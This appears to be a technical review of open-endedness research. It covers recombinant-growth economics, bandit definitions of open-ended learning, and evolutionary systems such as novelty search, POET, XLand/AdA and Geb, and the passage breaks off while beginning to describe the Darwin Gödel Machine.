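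Kauffman's argument is about transformational novelty. Longo and colleagues note that physicists can easily model a gas in which the number of particles changes, because the possible properties of each new particle are already known. The distinction between exploratory and transformational novelty is useful, but it depends on who is describing the system. To someone who described fish atom by atom, a swim bladder would be one more arrangement of atoms, and so only exploratory.

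In *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to create new concepts and purposes instead of only settling questions within existing ones. They use Kolmogorov complexity to argue that no system with a fixed rule and a fixed starting point can generate irreducible new information, because the rule, the starting point and the running time together give a short description of everything the system does. But this limit doesn't apply to a system that keeps taking in data from outside, and even a short description can have consequences that nobody knows.

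### Hash Chemistry: when groups count as new things

Hiroki Sayama's Hash Chemistry is a family of simple simulations built around expansive novelty. Particles of many types can form groups, and each group counts as an entity that can copy itself. With 1,000 types, there are 1,000 possible single particles, 500,500 pairs and about 167 million groups of three. Sayama calls this jump in the number of possibilities a "cardinality leap".

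The program scores groups of any size with a hash function, a standard tool that turns any data into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same data. Groups with higher scores tend to replace groups with lower ones. Each size has a highest-scoring group, but there are so many more groups of the next size up that one of them may well score higher.

*Hash Chemistry* (Horiguchi and Sayama, 2026) reviews how hard it was to make this work. The original version was slow, and its groups grew only to a limited size. A version without space kept adapting, and its groups kept growing, but it had little diversity. The first version on a grid did not adapt meaningfully. The next one, which treats each connected pattern of cells as an entity, kept adapting and growing, and also had diversity and interactions in space.

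They then tested 60 variants of it, with 30 runs of 2,000 steps each, on a grid of 100 by 100 cells. When patterns competed across the whole grid on their individual scores, a single pattern usually took over. When every contest depended on how the two opponents scored as a pair, patterns stayed small and none dominated. Combining mostly nearby opponents with occasional pair scores produced both large patterns and variety.

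Horiguchi and Sayama describe the growth as unbounded, but they measure complexity by size, and a finite grid limits how large a pattern can get. On much larger grids, some runs switched to a regime in which size became the dominant factor. This happened partly because the program chooses contestants by picking cells at random. A large pattern has more cells, so it enters more contests and gets more chances to copy itself. Growth in size can therefore result from how the program picks contestants rather than from any improvement in the patterns.

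Hash Chemistry also shows that a system can keep growing for a long time in a space that its designer has completely defined. The hash function fixes the score of every possible group before the run begins, though nobody has computed most of them. But the scores are arbitrary, so finding a good pattern doesn't help in finding a better one. And a pattern can only ever be useful for winning contests, whereas a swim bladder can also become a home for worms.

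## Do endless options mean endless improvement?

Even if a search never runs out of new things to try, it may stop finding much better ones. A cook can always invent another soup, but the best soup of the next century may taste about as good as today's best. Economists have studied a version of this problem in which people combine old ideas into new ones and keep the best. Zhu and Van Roy, researchers at Stanford, have studied another in which an agent can keep improving only if it keeps learning.

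### More ideas than anyone can test

The economist Martin Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compared inventors to plant breeders, who cross existing varieties to get new ones. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on theories of innovation, gives a numerical example. A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs. Suppose that 1% of pairs turn out to be useful, and that each useful pair becomes an idea that inventors can combine with all the others. If they test every new pair in every round, and you round down, the numbers grow like this:

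| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 100 | 149 | 209 | 316 | 596 | 1,871 | 17,591 |
| New pairs to test | 4,950 | 6,076 | 10,710 | 28,034 | 127,540 | 1.6 million | 153 million |

The TAP equation explodes in the same way, but Weitzman's model includes the cost of testing. If each test costs $1 million, the entire US economic output of 2020, about $21 trillion, would pay for 21 million tests a year. That is enough for round 5 but not for round 6. From then on, the number of untested pairs hardly matters, and progress depends on how much people spend on research. Useful ideas raise income, and part of that income pays for more tests, so the economy can grow at a steady percentage rate.

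The economy may also stop growing. Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, let people in Weitzman's model choose how much to spend on research. They found that growth continues only if the long-run return on investment is high enough to make up for people's impatience and the economy starts with enough capital. Otherwise people stop paying for research, and the economy stagnates with many promising ideas untested.

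Steady growth in Weitzman's model also requires that the useful share of ideas doesn't shrink towards zero. The model counts useful ideas but doesn't measure how good they are. The light bulb, for example, mattered because it was better than the candle, not because it gave people a second source of light.

### The best of 2^n recipes

In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023), the economist Charles Jones models ideas as recipes that vary in quality. Each of n ingredients is either in or out, so there are 2^n possible recipes. When the economist Paul Romer presented similar calculations at a seminar, George Akerlof is said to have asked whether most of the combinations weren't "like chicken ice cream". To allow for bad combinations, Jones gives each recipe a random value, independent of the others. He counts only the best recipe, since nobody would keep using a worse one.

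The chance of finding a new best recipe doesn't depend on how the values are distributed. After K recipes, the chance that the next one beats them all is about 1 in K, just as today has about a 1 in K chance of being the hottest of the last K days if the climate is stable. How much a new record improves on the old one, however, depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how rare very high values are. Consider three cases:

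- Fixed maximum: every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The best of K recipes is then worth K/(K + 1) on average, which never reaches 1.
- Exponential: the share of recipes worth more than x is e^−x, so each extra point of value makes a recipe about 2.7 times rarer. The best of K is worth about ln K + 0.58 on average. One more ingredient doubles K and so adds ln 2, or about 0.69.
- Heavy-tailed: the share of recipes worth more than x is 1/x², for x of at least 1. A recipe twice as good is only four times rarer, however good it already is. The best of K is worth about 1.77 times the square root of K on average, so each ingredient multiplies it by about 1.41.

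| Ingredients | Recipes | Best value, fixed maximum | Best value, exponential | Best value, heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.999 | 7.5 | 57 |
| 20 | 1 million | 0.999999 | 14.4 | 1,815 |
| 30 | 1 billion | 0.999999999 | 21.4 | 58,000 |

A cook who tried all 1,024 recipes would set about 7.5 records on average in each of these cases, and about 14.4 after a million recipes. With a fixed maximum, the later records are tiny improvements. In the exponential case, each record adds 1 on average, and in the heavy-tailed case, each record beats the last by a percentage that doesn't shrink. Progress can therefore stall even when there is always something better to find, so the shape of the tail matters as much as the size of the space.

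Jones mainly wanted to explain how economies sustain steady percentage growth. Samuel Kortum's earlier model required a heavy tail to produce such growth. Jones showed that an exponential tail is enough if the number of ingredients grows exponentially, because the best value then grows at the same rate. If the values follow a bell curve, it grows at half that rate. In Jones's model, the number of ingredients grows exponentially because the number of researchers does. If the population stopped growing, productivity would still rise, but by a smaller and smaller percentage each year.

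Patents give some evidence about which tail real ideas have. If the tail is heavy, each new record is a large improvement, so a constant number of records per year is enough for steady growth. If the tail is exponential, the improvements are smaller, so steady growth needs more and more records each year. American inventors received about 40,000 US patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fits a heavy tail. But by 2019 the total, including patents granted to foreign inventors, had reached 390,000 a year. The number of "breakthrough" patents, which other researchers identified from the patents' text, also rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century. Jones concludes that the data fit thinner tails better, but acknowledges that changes in patent law may explain part of the rise. The breakthrough count was also roughly flat from 1950 to 1980, though a steady rise would have fitted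 the model better.

### Who tests a billion recipes?

With 30 ingredients, there are a billion recipes to test, and with 40 there are a trillion. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out that if every test costs something, the number of tests can't grow much faster than the economy that pays for them. In the exponential case, the best recipe would then improve by roughly the same amount each year, so its percentage growth rate would fall towards zero.

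Jones replies that people may be able to discard bad ideas with almost no effort, as chess grandmasters ignore most possible moves. The mathematician Henri Poincaré thought that useless combinations never enter an inventor's mind. The economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl doubt that such a shortcut can work forever, even with AI. Just 266 ideas can be combined in about 10^80 ways, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no machine could go through them all.

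A machine wouldn't have to, though, if it could learn from a few tests which other combinations were promising. People can dismiss chicken ice cream without tasting it because they know something about chicken and about ice cream. Jones's model rules this out by assuming that the values of different combinations are independent. A cook who tried chicken ice cream would learn nothing about beef ice cream, and no amount of experience would help the cook guess which recipes to skip. Jones leaves related recipes for future work and expects similar results if only very similar recipes have related values. That may be right, but research is efficient mostly because people can also learn about combinations that aren't very similar to the ones they've tried.

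### How much does an agent need to know?

Zhu and Van Roy study learning directly, using a bandit problem, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". At each step an agent picks an action and receives a reward. It doesn't know in advance how good the actions are, so it has to decide when to explore, by trying something it knows little about, and when to exploit, by repeating what has worked.

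*Exploration Unbound* (Arumugam, Xu and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a student who guesses the digits of π. A teacher pays for a correct sequence and charges for a wrong one, and both amounts increase with the sequence's length. The paper proves that in a generalized version of this game, with no limit on the payments, a student who ever stops exploring does worse than possible. A student who always explores also does worse than possible, because wrong guesses lose money. The best strategy over any fixed period chooses at random between exploring and using what the student already knows.

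To measure how much there is to learn, Zhu and Van Roy define the bit-equivalent of a reward level as the least information about the environment that an agent needs, on average, to reach that level. In symbols:

B_ρ = the smallest I(θ; A) among all ways of choosing an action A whose expected reward is at least ρ

Here θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, and the mutual information I(θ; A) measures how closely the choice of action depends on them. Its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

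Suppose a dollar is behind one of 1,000 doors. An agent that guesses at random wins a tenth of a cent on average and needs no information. It needs ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, to win every time, and about 2.8 nats to win half the time.

Zhu and Van Roy then convert the agent's expected reward at each step to its bit-equivalent and average the results over the first T steps. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can make this average grow at least in proportion to T. Such an agent, if it runs ten times as long, reaches rewards that require about ten times as much information.

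By this standard, most of the bandit problems that researchers usually study are not open-ended:

- If the set of actions A is finite, the bit-equivalent can never exceed log|A|, because picking one action takes no more information than that. For 1,000 actions the cap is 6.9 nats. The agent may learn far more, such as a machine's payout to a thousand decimal places, but the extra digits don't help it choose.
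- If the reward is a weighted sum of a fixed number of hidden quantities plus random noise, the agent only measures the same quantities more and more precisely. The information it gains grows with the logarithm of T.
- If there are infinitely many actions with unrelated values, the agent can have tried at most T of them after T steps. Picking the best of those takes at most log T, which is 13.8 nats after a million steps.

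The cap for finite sets applies to any real agent with only finitely many actions, but it can be very high. If an action is writing a text of a million letters and spaces, the cap is about 3.3 million nats.

The result for unrelated actions is more surprising because it covers recipes from the heavy-tailed case. The best recipe found in a million tests is worth about 1,770 on average, and that average would rise without limit with more tests. Zhu and Van Roy still don't count such an environment as open-ended, because they define open-endedness by how much knowledge an improvement requires, not by the size of the improvement.

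### The insatiable bandit

Zhu and Van Roy also built an environment that is open-ended, the insatiable linear bandit. It works like an endless row of switches, each with a hidden value. The values follow a bell curve with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, so about 16% are positive. At each step, the agent turns on any finite set of switches and receives the sum of their values plus random noise.

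An agent that knows the first m switches can turn on only the good ones and earn about 0.083 per known switch, or 83 for a thousand. It can always earn more by learning about more switches. Zhu and Van Roy proved that each unit of expected reward requires at least two nats of information, so a reward of 83 requires at least 166 nats. They also proved that the average bit-equivalent can grow in proportion to time but no faster.

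The first n switches have 2^n possible settings, just as n ingredients make 2^n recipes. But each switch contributes the same amount in every setting, so the agent can test switches one at a time and keep the good ones. Without noise, ten tests are enough to find the best of 1,024 settings, whereas a cook whose recipes have unrelated values would have to try all 1,024. After a million tests, the agent would earn about 83,000 by turning on the good switches, while the best of a million unrelated recipes would be worth only 14.4 in the exponential case. Both worlds offer endless combinations, but the agent does better with switches because what it learns from one test remains useful in all later ones.

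The environment can still be open-ended when the reward is limited. In a second version, a formula converts the sum of the values into a reward between 0 and 1, and each step closer to 1 takes more information. By Zhu and Van Roy's bound, a reward of 0.9 requires at least 3.2 nats of information, 0.99 at least 7.8, and 0.999 at least 12.4.

This version also shows the definition's main weakness. The proof uses an agent that tests one new switch at each step, without noise. The constants in the proof imply that its expected reward is at least 0.987 after 100 steps and at least 0.99996 after 200. The agent can always learn more, and doing so always increases its expected reward, but everything it learns after step 200 can add less than 0.00004 per step in total. If each test reduced the reward by a fixed amount, however small, testing would eventually stop being worthwhile. An environment can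 therefore be open-ended in this sense even when progress has practically stopped, as with recipes that have a fixed maximum.

### Why the standard method fails

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, is a common way to balance exploring and exploiting. The agent keeps a probability distribution over everything it doesn't know. At each step it draws one guess at random from that distribution, acts as if the guess were true, and updates the distribution with the result. When the agent is unsure about an action, some of its guesses about that action will be optimistic, so it will sometimes try it.

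With infinitely many switches, this fails immediately. The agent has tested only finitely many, and its random guess makes about 16% of the others look good. It therefore tries to turn on infinitely many switches, which isn't an allowed action. Limiting the agent to the first M switches doesn't help, because its expected loss grows without limit as M increases. An untested switch is worth −1 on average, whatever the agent guesses, so with 1,000 untested switches it turns on about 159 and has an expected loss of about 159. Keeping M small permanently avoids such losses but caps the bit-equivalent at M log 2, which is 6.9 nats for ten switches.

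Zhu and Van Roy's solution, truncated Thompson sampling, raises the limit gradually. It divides time into periods of 1, 2, 4, 8, ... steps. In each period, the agent does ordinary Thompson sampling on only the first few switches, whose number is a small, fixed fraction of the period's length (but at least one). The agent carries what it has learned into the next period. For a period of n steps, the potential gain and the loss from exploring both grow roughly as n², but reducing the fraction of switches shrinks the loss faster than the gain. A small enough fraction therefore guarantees a net gain. The constants in the proof allow only about one switch for every 18,000 steps, though such proofs are usually much more conservative than necessary.

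Arumugam and colleagues had seen a smaller benefit from the same principle when they had programs guess the first two digits of π. Ordinary Thompson sampling needed up to 90 guesses because it tried only complete two-digit answers, while a program that aimed for one digit at a time needed at most 20.

But both programs had help. The teacher rewarded a correct first digit, and the designers of truncated Thompson sampling knew how the switches worked and how fast to add new ones. Zhu and Van Roy acknowledge that the method may be fragile in practice because the sequence of targets has to be set in advance. The algorithm doesn't have to choose its next target, which is often the hardest part of research.

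### Novelty, learnability and improvement

Zhu and Van Roy proposed their definition because they think Hughes and colleagues' two conditions, novelty and learnability, don't ensure improvement. A chess program might keep developing new styles of play, each easier to understand for someone who had followed the earlier ones, but lose as often as ever. It would still be open-ended under the older definition.

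The novelty condition doesn't guarantee improvement, even if an observer who cares about winning chooses to predict only the program's win rate, as a defender could suggest. It requires only that the win rate become harder to predict, so a program whose results varied more and more could meet it without getting better.

A better defense is that Zhu and Van Roy need a reward function fixed in advance, and the most important examples of open-endedness don't have one. Nobody scored Picbreeder's images against a goal, and evolution had no preset reward for eyes or wings. Hughes and colleagues built on Stanley and Lehman's work on stepping stones. If the fixed reward were for computing, a definition that counts only gains in that reward would exclude the invention of the vacuum tube, even though it was a stepping stone to computers.

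They also admit that their conditions don't guarantee that a system explores its whole problem. Their example is AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo. Other researchers beat reimplementations of AlphaZero with strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn. A system can keep surprising experts and still have an obvious weakness, which supports Zhu and Van Roy's point that novelty is no substitute for measuring performance.

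Their definition is therefore more useful for an agent with a clear goal, such as a program that designs better batteries. The older definition suits evolution or science as a whole, where new goals also appear. A process can meet either definition without producing large improvements.

### What the models take for granted

Each model assumes the feature that determines its answer. Jones has to choose a tail, and we can't tell from past inventions how far the real one extends. If people have tried a million recipes and the best is worth 14, the tail could be exponential, or it could look exponential up to 15 and then end. Even a known maximum might not matter much for the economy. A lamp can't turn more than 100% of its electricity into light, but people can invent other uses for electricity. Jones's model leaves this out because it keeps the range of products fixed.

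Zhu and Van Roy assume that there are infinitely many switches, that a fixed share of them are good, and that good switches never interfere with one another. Real improvements often interfere, as when a bigger battery gives a phone more power but makes it heavier.

Both models also leave out most of the difficulty of getting from one discovery to the next. In a bandit problem, every action is available from the first step, so the agent never needs one discovery to make another possible. Zhu and Van Roy acknowledge this limitation and want to extend their definition to environments that change. Jones notes that a new recipe can serve as an ingredient, so the telephone and the semiconductor had to come before the smartphone. But the growth formula includes only the number of ingredients, not the order in which people find them. A real search could therefore get stuck because it never found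 a necessary intermediate discovery, even in a world that contains endless improvements and passes Zhu and Van Roy's test.

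## Where have evolutionary and game-playing systems stalled?

Before language models dominated the field, researchers built several programs to find stepping stones without a specified goal. These programs solved problems that direct training could not, but most then slowed down, or their builders expected them to.

### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley's remedy for deceptive objectives was novelty search, which rewards a candidate for behaving differently from earlier ones and ignores how close it gets to the goal. Lehman and Stanley tested it on simulated robots that had to find their way through a maze. A small neural network steered each robot, and the program recorded only where the robot was when time ran out. The search works like this:

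1. Run each robot and note where it ends up.
2. Compare that place with the end points of the other current robots and with an archive of unusual end points from the past.
3. Score the robot by its average squared distance to the k nearest of these points. If k is 3 and the nearest points are 1, 2 and 4 units away, the score is (1 + 4 + 16)/3 = 7.
4. Add the end point to the archive if the score is above a threshold.
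5. Copy the highest-scoring robots with random changes and return to step 1.

For comparison, they ran the same evolutionary algorithm with two other scores: fitness, meaning how close to the goal the robot ended up, and a random number. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the goal.

| Maze | Novelty search | Search by fitness | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
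| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

In the hard maze, several dead ends lie close to the goal, and fitness-based search got stuck in them. Novelty search stopped rewarding robots for reaching a dead end once a few had been there. It needed about 35,000 robots on average to solve the hard maze, while fitness-based search usually failed even with 250,000.

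The last row of the table shows how much this success depended on the walls. Novelty search worked well in the closed maze because a robot could reach new places only by getting better at navigating. With two walls removed, a robot could wander off into empty space and end up somewhere new every time without learning to steer around anything.

Someone also has to choose how to describe behavior. When Lehman and Stanley recorded only a robot's distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs, because robots in different parts of the maze then looked the same.

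### POET

Since a closed maze has only so many places to reach, the obvious next step was to let the program change the maze too. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, did this with two-legged walkers on simulated obstacle courses. POET keeps a list of pairs, each made up of one course and one neural network that is learning to walk it. It starts with flat ground and an untrained walker, and then repeats three steps:

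- Create courses. POET copies courses whose walkers are doing well and makes random changes, such as wider gaps or higher stumps. It keeps a copy only if a walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, so that the course is neither too hard nor too easy, and it gives priority to the most unusual ones. Once the list is full, the oldest pairs drop out.
- Train. Each walker practices on its own course.
- Transfer. From time to time, POET tries every walker on the other courses. If a visitor does better than the local walker, a copy of the visitor takes its place.

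One run shows how transfer to a harder course and back can help a walker improve on an easier one. A walker on flat ground had learned to move forward in a crouch. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling until, several hundred rounds later, it learned to stand and jump. POET then transferred the standing walker back to the flat ground. After further training it scored 349 there, while the crouching walker reached 309 with the same amount of training.

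Wang and colleagues then trained new walkers from scratch on courses that POET had generated and solved. A score of 230 counts as a solution, but the best of five attempts scored 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps. Walkers lose 100 points for falling, so they had learned to stop in front of the first difficult obstacle. Wang and colleagues also tried raising the difficulty step by step from flat ground to the target course, which often worked for the easier targets but not for the hard ones.

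These comparisons favor POET, because every target was a course that POET had already solved. The step-by-step method also got only as much training as POET had used on the line of ancestors leading to each target, not as much as POET had used in the whole run. A fairer test compared POET with a version that had transfers switched off, since both could invent their own courses. Without transfers, POET solved no courses in the hardest class, where gaps are at least twice as wide and the ground at least 4.5 times as rough as in the standard benchmark. This is good evidence that stepping stones from other courses matter.

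### Enhanced POET and ANNECS

The first POET runs lasted about ten days, which was too short to show whether the program would keep going. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*, ran it for longer and introduced a way to measure its progress, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved, or ANNECS. A new course adds one to the count if it meets two conditions:

- It is neither too easy nor too hard when tested against all the walkers that the run has produced so far.
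- Some walker eventually solves it.

A run therefore gets no credit for courses that its old walkers can already cross easily, or for courses that nobody ever crosses.

By this measure, the original POET reached a plateau after about 20,000 iterations. Wang and colleagues blame the way it described each course, using a short list of numbers such as stump height and gap width. This allowed only a few kinds of obstacle, all with regular shapes. In Enhanced POET, a small neural network draws the ground. The network can grow during a run, so in theory it can draw any landscape. Its count was still rising when the runs ended at 60,000 iterations, though slightly more slowly after 30,000.

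The new version also measured a course's novelty by how the course changed the ranking of the walkers. For example, a walker that holds one leg high wastes energy on flat ground and comes last there, but it may come first among tall stumps. The new version had a stricter rule for transfers, too. Wang and colleagues tested these two changes separately on the old kind of course. Each produced the same variety and difficulty as the original, but the novelty measure took 82% more computation and the stricter transfer rule took 20% less. Neither change seems to account for the longer run of inventions, so the richer courses are probably the main cause. The tests don't settle this, because they checked only whether the program could match the original, not how long it could continue.

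The slowdown after 30,000 iterations could mean that Enhanced POET was also running out of new courses. Wang and colleagues think instead that harder courses take longer to learn, but they didn't publish the data behind this explanation. They do expect the count to flatten eventually, because the algorithm will have tried every course the walker can physically cross in such a simple world. They call the algorithm itself "arguably unbounded" and attribute the limit to the obstacle courses. They may be right, but confirming it would require a run in a world without such limits.

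ANNECS also gives every course the same weight. A new pattern of bumps that trips up the existing walkers adds as much to the count as the first staircase did, so the count could keep rising long after the courses had stopped being interesting.

### XLand and AdA

DeepMind's *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) introduced a much larger world called XLand, a simulated three-dimensional space in which each task combines a landscape, a game and sometimes other players. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), Bauer, Baumli and colleagues added rules that the player may have to discover. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both vanish and a purple cube appear. Their agent, AdA, gets several attempts at each task and remembers the earlier ones, so it can experiment in early attempts and apply the results in later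 ones.

The rules allow at least 10^40 tasks. Bauer and colleagues generated 25 billion of them in advance by combining 50,000 landscapes with 500,000 games. Most random tasks are too easy or too hard to learn from, so they tried two ways of selecting better ones. The first compares AdA's score on a task with that of a player that does nothing, and uses the task only if AdA seems to have something to learn from it. The second keeps an archive of the tasks on which AdA seems to fall furthest short of what it could achieve, and replaces them as AdA improves. Both worked much better than choosing at random, and the archive worked best. The selected tasks also became more complex during training, although neither method selects for complexity directly.

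AdA did better with more attempts on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks. On 30 tasks designed by hand, it improved about as quickly as human players who had practiced in XLand. But it failed at a few tasks that people could solve, including one that required using an object as a tool to move another, which rarely comes up in XLand.

The AdA paper only partly supports the claim by Hughes and colleagues that AdA's novelty leveled off after about a month. Bauer and colleagues trained a smaller "teacher" network for a week and then AdA itself for four weeks, after which AdA still "had not reached convergence". They also report that improvement had slowed for agents of every size in another set of experiments. They measured scores, not how new AdA's abilities looked to an observer. These results show that learning slowed and that a plateau was likely at some point, but not that it came after a month.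 Hughes, who worked on both papers, and his colleagues expect that AdA would almost certainly stop being open-ended with ten times as much computation. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody has published such a run.

AdA can't have run out of tasks, since its pool of 25 billion held only about one in every 4 × 10^29 possible tasks. But designers built them all from four shapes, three colors, and a handful of relations such as "near" and "hold". A player who has mastered these may find little new in the remaining tasks.

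### AlphaGo and self-play

A program that plays against itself doesn't need anyone to design harder tasks, because its opponent improves whenever it does. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended for this reason, along with programs that learned chess, StarCraft II and the board game Stratego in a similar way. But they call it narrow. The rules of Go keep the search manageable, and people can learn from AlphaGo's moves largely because people invented the game. Self-play can't by itself produce discoveries that require combining ideas from different fields. Wang and colleagues similarly argued in their first POET paper that no amount of practice at a fixed task like Go would lead a program to write poetry or invent mathematics.

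Like chess, Go can in principle be solved, and a program that found the perfect strategy would have nothing left to discover about winning. AlphaGo never found that strategy. It stopped because DeepMind chose to retire it from competition in 2017, and the company presented a stronger successor the same year.

Self-play can also stall long before it exhausts a game's possible strategies. Lehman and Stanley describe three ways this happens when competitors evolve together. The competitors may settle into a mediocre stalemate. They may cycle through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each new strategy beats the last but none is better overall. Or one side may get so far ahead that the other loses every time, and its results no longer show which changes help.

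### Geb

Alastair Channon's Geb is the main counterexample to this pattern. Its creatures have evolving neural networks and compete in a simulated world with no fitness function. *Passing the ALife test* (Channon, 2001) reported that Geb was the first autonomous artificial system to pass the test based on Bedau's activity statistics. Channon then looked for weaknesses in the test and found two. *Improving and still passing the ALife test* revised the test, and Geb passed again. As of 2019, no other system had passed the revised version.

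Critics mostly accept that Geb passed the test but doubt that passing means much, since its creatures seemed to learn little beyond chasing each other. Lehman and Stanley write that no system that passes, including Geb, comes near the diversity or complexity of nature. They add that many researchers have concluded that artificial worlds need to be more detailed and lifelike.

Channon later studied complexity directly in *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb* (2019), by increasing the size of the world, which limits the population, and the number of neurons a creature may have. The complexity of the most complex creature leveled off when Channon increased only one of these, but with both increased together, it kept growing for as long as the experiment could measure it.

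However, complexity grew only logarithmically with the limits. If raising both limits from 1,000 to 10,000 adds a certain amount of complexity, adding the same amount again takes limits of 100,000, and then a million. Geb may therefore have no ceiling in a world that can keep growing, but each further gain takes about ten times the resources of the one before. This evidence gives more support to the idea that Geb can keep producing new things than to the idea that they will stay worth the resources.

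### Why do these systems stall?

Researchers have suggested four main reasons for plateaus. The environment may be too simple, the agents may be too small, the run may have too little computation, or the program may lack some principle that natural evolution has. The obvious way to tell these apart is to change one thing and leave the rest alone:

| Suspected cause | What to change | Result to expect if the suspicion is right |
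|---|---|---|
| Simple environment | Allow more kinds of task | The plateau comes later or disappears |
| Small agents | Enlarge the neural networks | Agents solve tasks on which smaller ones were stuck |
| Too little computation | Run the same program for longer | New artifacts keep coming, perhaps more slowly |
| Missing principle | Add a mechanism, with everything else the same size | The new version passes the point where the old one stopped |

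AdA is a clear example on a small scale. When Bauer and colleagues trained agents with at most six attempts per task, the agents stopped improving after about 13 attempts. The cause could have been a short memory or too little practice with long tasks. A longer memory alone didn't help, but training with up to 24 attempts did, and combining both changes worked best. The agents then kept improving over sessions of more than half an hour.

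In *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning*, Nasir, Beukman and colleagues (2022) asked whether small agents were limiting Enhanced POET. They compared walkers with three kinds of network: two layers of 20 neurons, two layers of 40, and networks that could grow. The smallest networks solved far fewer courses than the larger fixed ones, which suggests that size matters. Progress with the larger fixed networks slowed after about 13,000 iterations, while the best version with growing networks kept a steady pace. Nasir and colleagues concluded that any fixed network will eventually be too small, and that a bigger one only delays the plateau.

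Their own results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. The growing networks that did best generally had fewer neurons than the fixed ones, so the fixed networks can't have slowed down simply because they had too few. The growing version also used a different training method and more computation. They ran each version only twice, because a single run took 50,000 to 200,000 processor hours. In the earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues, networks with the same two layers of 40 neurons slowed down only after 30,000 iterations. That experiment kept 40 courses active at a time instead of 20, so the number of active courses may also matter.

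Changing one thing at a time can also give the wrong answer. Bauer and colleagues found that a network with 265 million adjustable parameters did much worse than one with 23 million when both learned from scratch. The larger network did better than the smaller one only after it had spent its first four billion steps learning from a small network that had already trained. Increasing the size alone would have suggested that size wasn't the problem. Similarly, in Geb, enlarging only the world or only the creatures would have suggested a fixed ceiling.

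A reliable experiment therefore has to test combinations of the environment, the agents and the amount of computation. Testing each at two levels gives eight combinations. Nasir and colleagues' runs that used the least computation took 50,000 processor hours each. At that rate, running every combination five times would take two million processor hours.

The argument that computation is the main limit rests largely on Geb. *Practical Steps Toward Indefinite Scalability* (2020) cites Channon's results as evidence that a lack of computing power is at least partly holding back artificial life. It adds that single processors have almost stopped getting faster, so larger worlds will have to run on many processors. But more computation doesn't always help. The original POET invented little more after its count leveled off, even though it had plenty of time left.

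A missing principle is the hardest of the four to test, because researchers can only add or remove mechanisms they already know. Removing transfer from POET, for example, left it unable to solve the hardest courses. If a system still stalled with a rich environment, large agents and ample computation, that would suggest something else was missing, but it wouldn't show what.

Some experiments from 2025 and 2026 follow this approach. López-Díaz and colleagues compared mechanisms in Boolean networks of the same size, and Horiguchi and Sayama compared variants of Hash Chemistry on one grid before enlarging the grid. Patterns sometimes spread for different reasons on the larger grids, so enlarging a system can change how it evolves as well as how far.

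Hughes and colleagues instead proposed getting past the plateau by using language models to invent tasks and write programs. Text can describe far more kinds of task than a list of stump heights or colored shapes can. But such a system usually also has much larger networks and uses far more computation, so if it keeps going longer than POET did, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible.

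## Can systems built on language models go on discovering?

Language models have learned from much of what people have written, so they might supply the variety that earlier systems lacked. But Hughes and colleagues don't expect a model trained on a fixed dataset to keep making discoveries by itself, because an observer who had learned the patterns in that dataset would eventually stop being surprised. They acknowledge that companies regularly retrain their models on new data, some of which comes from people using the models. They also note that a model's output depends on its context, the text it receives while it runs. New context can lead the model to new combinations of ideas, but something outside the model has to check which ones are valid.

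Hughes and colleagues think developers could in principle collect a dataset that teaches discovery, but that doing so would be inefficient. The dataset would have to show how ideas and inventions developed, and people seldom record that neatly or completely. Hughes and colleagues instead propose that a system produce its own data as scientists do, by forming hypotheses, testing them and building on the results. A language model would supply the hypotheses, and an open-ended search would decide what to try next.

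### Models that mutate and models that judge

An evolutionary algorithm produces variants and chooses among them, and a language model can help with both. A random change to a computer program usually breaks it, but a language model can make a change with a purpose, such as adding a check for walls to the code that steers a robot.

Choosing tasks for an agent is harder. A program can rule out tasks that are too easy or too hard by measuring whether the agent is making progress on them. But an agent can make progress forever on trivial tasks, such as collecting two pieces of wood, then three, then four. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune, 2023) uses a language model to predict which of the learnable tasks people would find interestingly different from those the agent has already mastered.

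OMNI chose from tasks that already existed. In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), Faldor, Zhang and colleagues had language models write the tasks too:

1. The program retrieves earlier tasks from an archive, including some that agents failed to learn.
2. A model describes a new task in words and writes the code that simulates it.
3. A model compares the task with similar ones in the archive and rejects it if it isn't interestingly new.
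4. An agent trains on the task, and the program adds the result to the archive.

The judge is this method's weak point, because a model that has learned what people found interesting in the past may reject a stepping stone that nobody would have recognized. Roberta Raileanu, who leads Google DeepMind's open-endedness team, also uses language models to judge what people would find interesting. Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026), a report on one of her talks, calls this a stopgap, because novelty and interest are hard to measure.

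### An agent that rewrites itself

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

Their system evolves coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model and the Python code around it, which contains its instructions, its tools and the order in which it uses them. The model stays fixed and the code evolves. Each round goes like this:

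1. The system picks a parent from an archive. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some.
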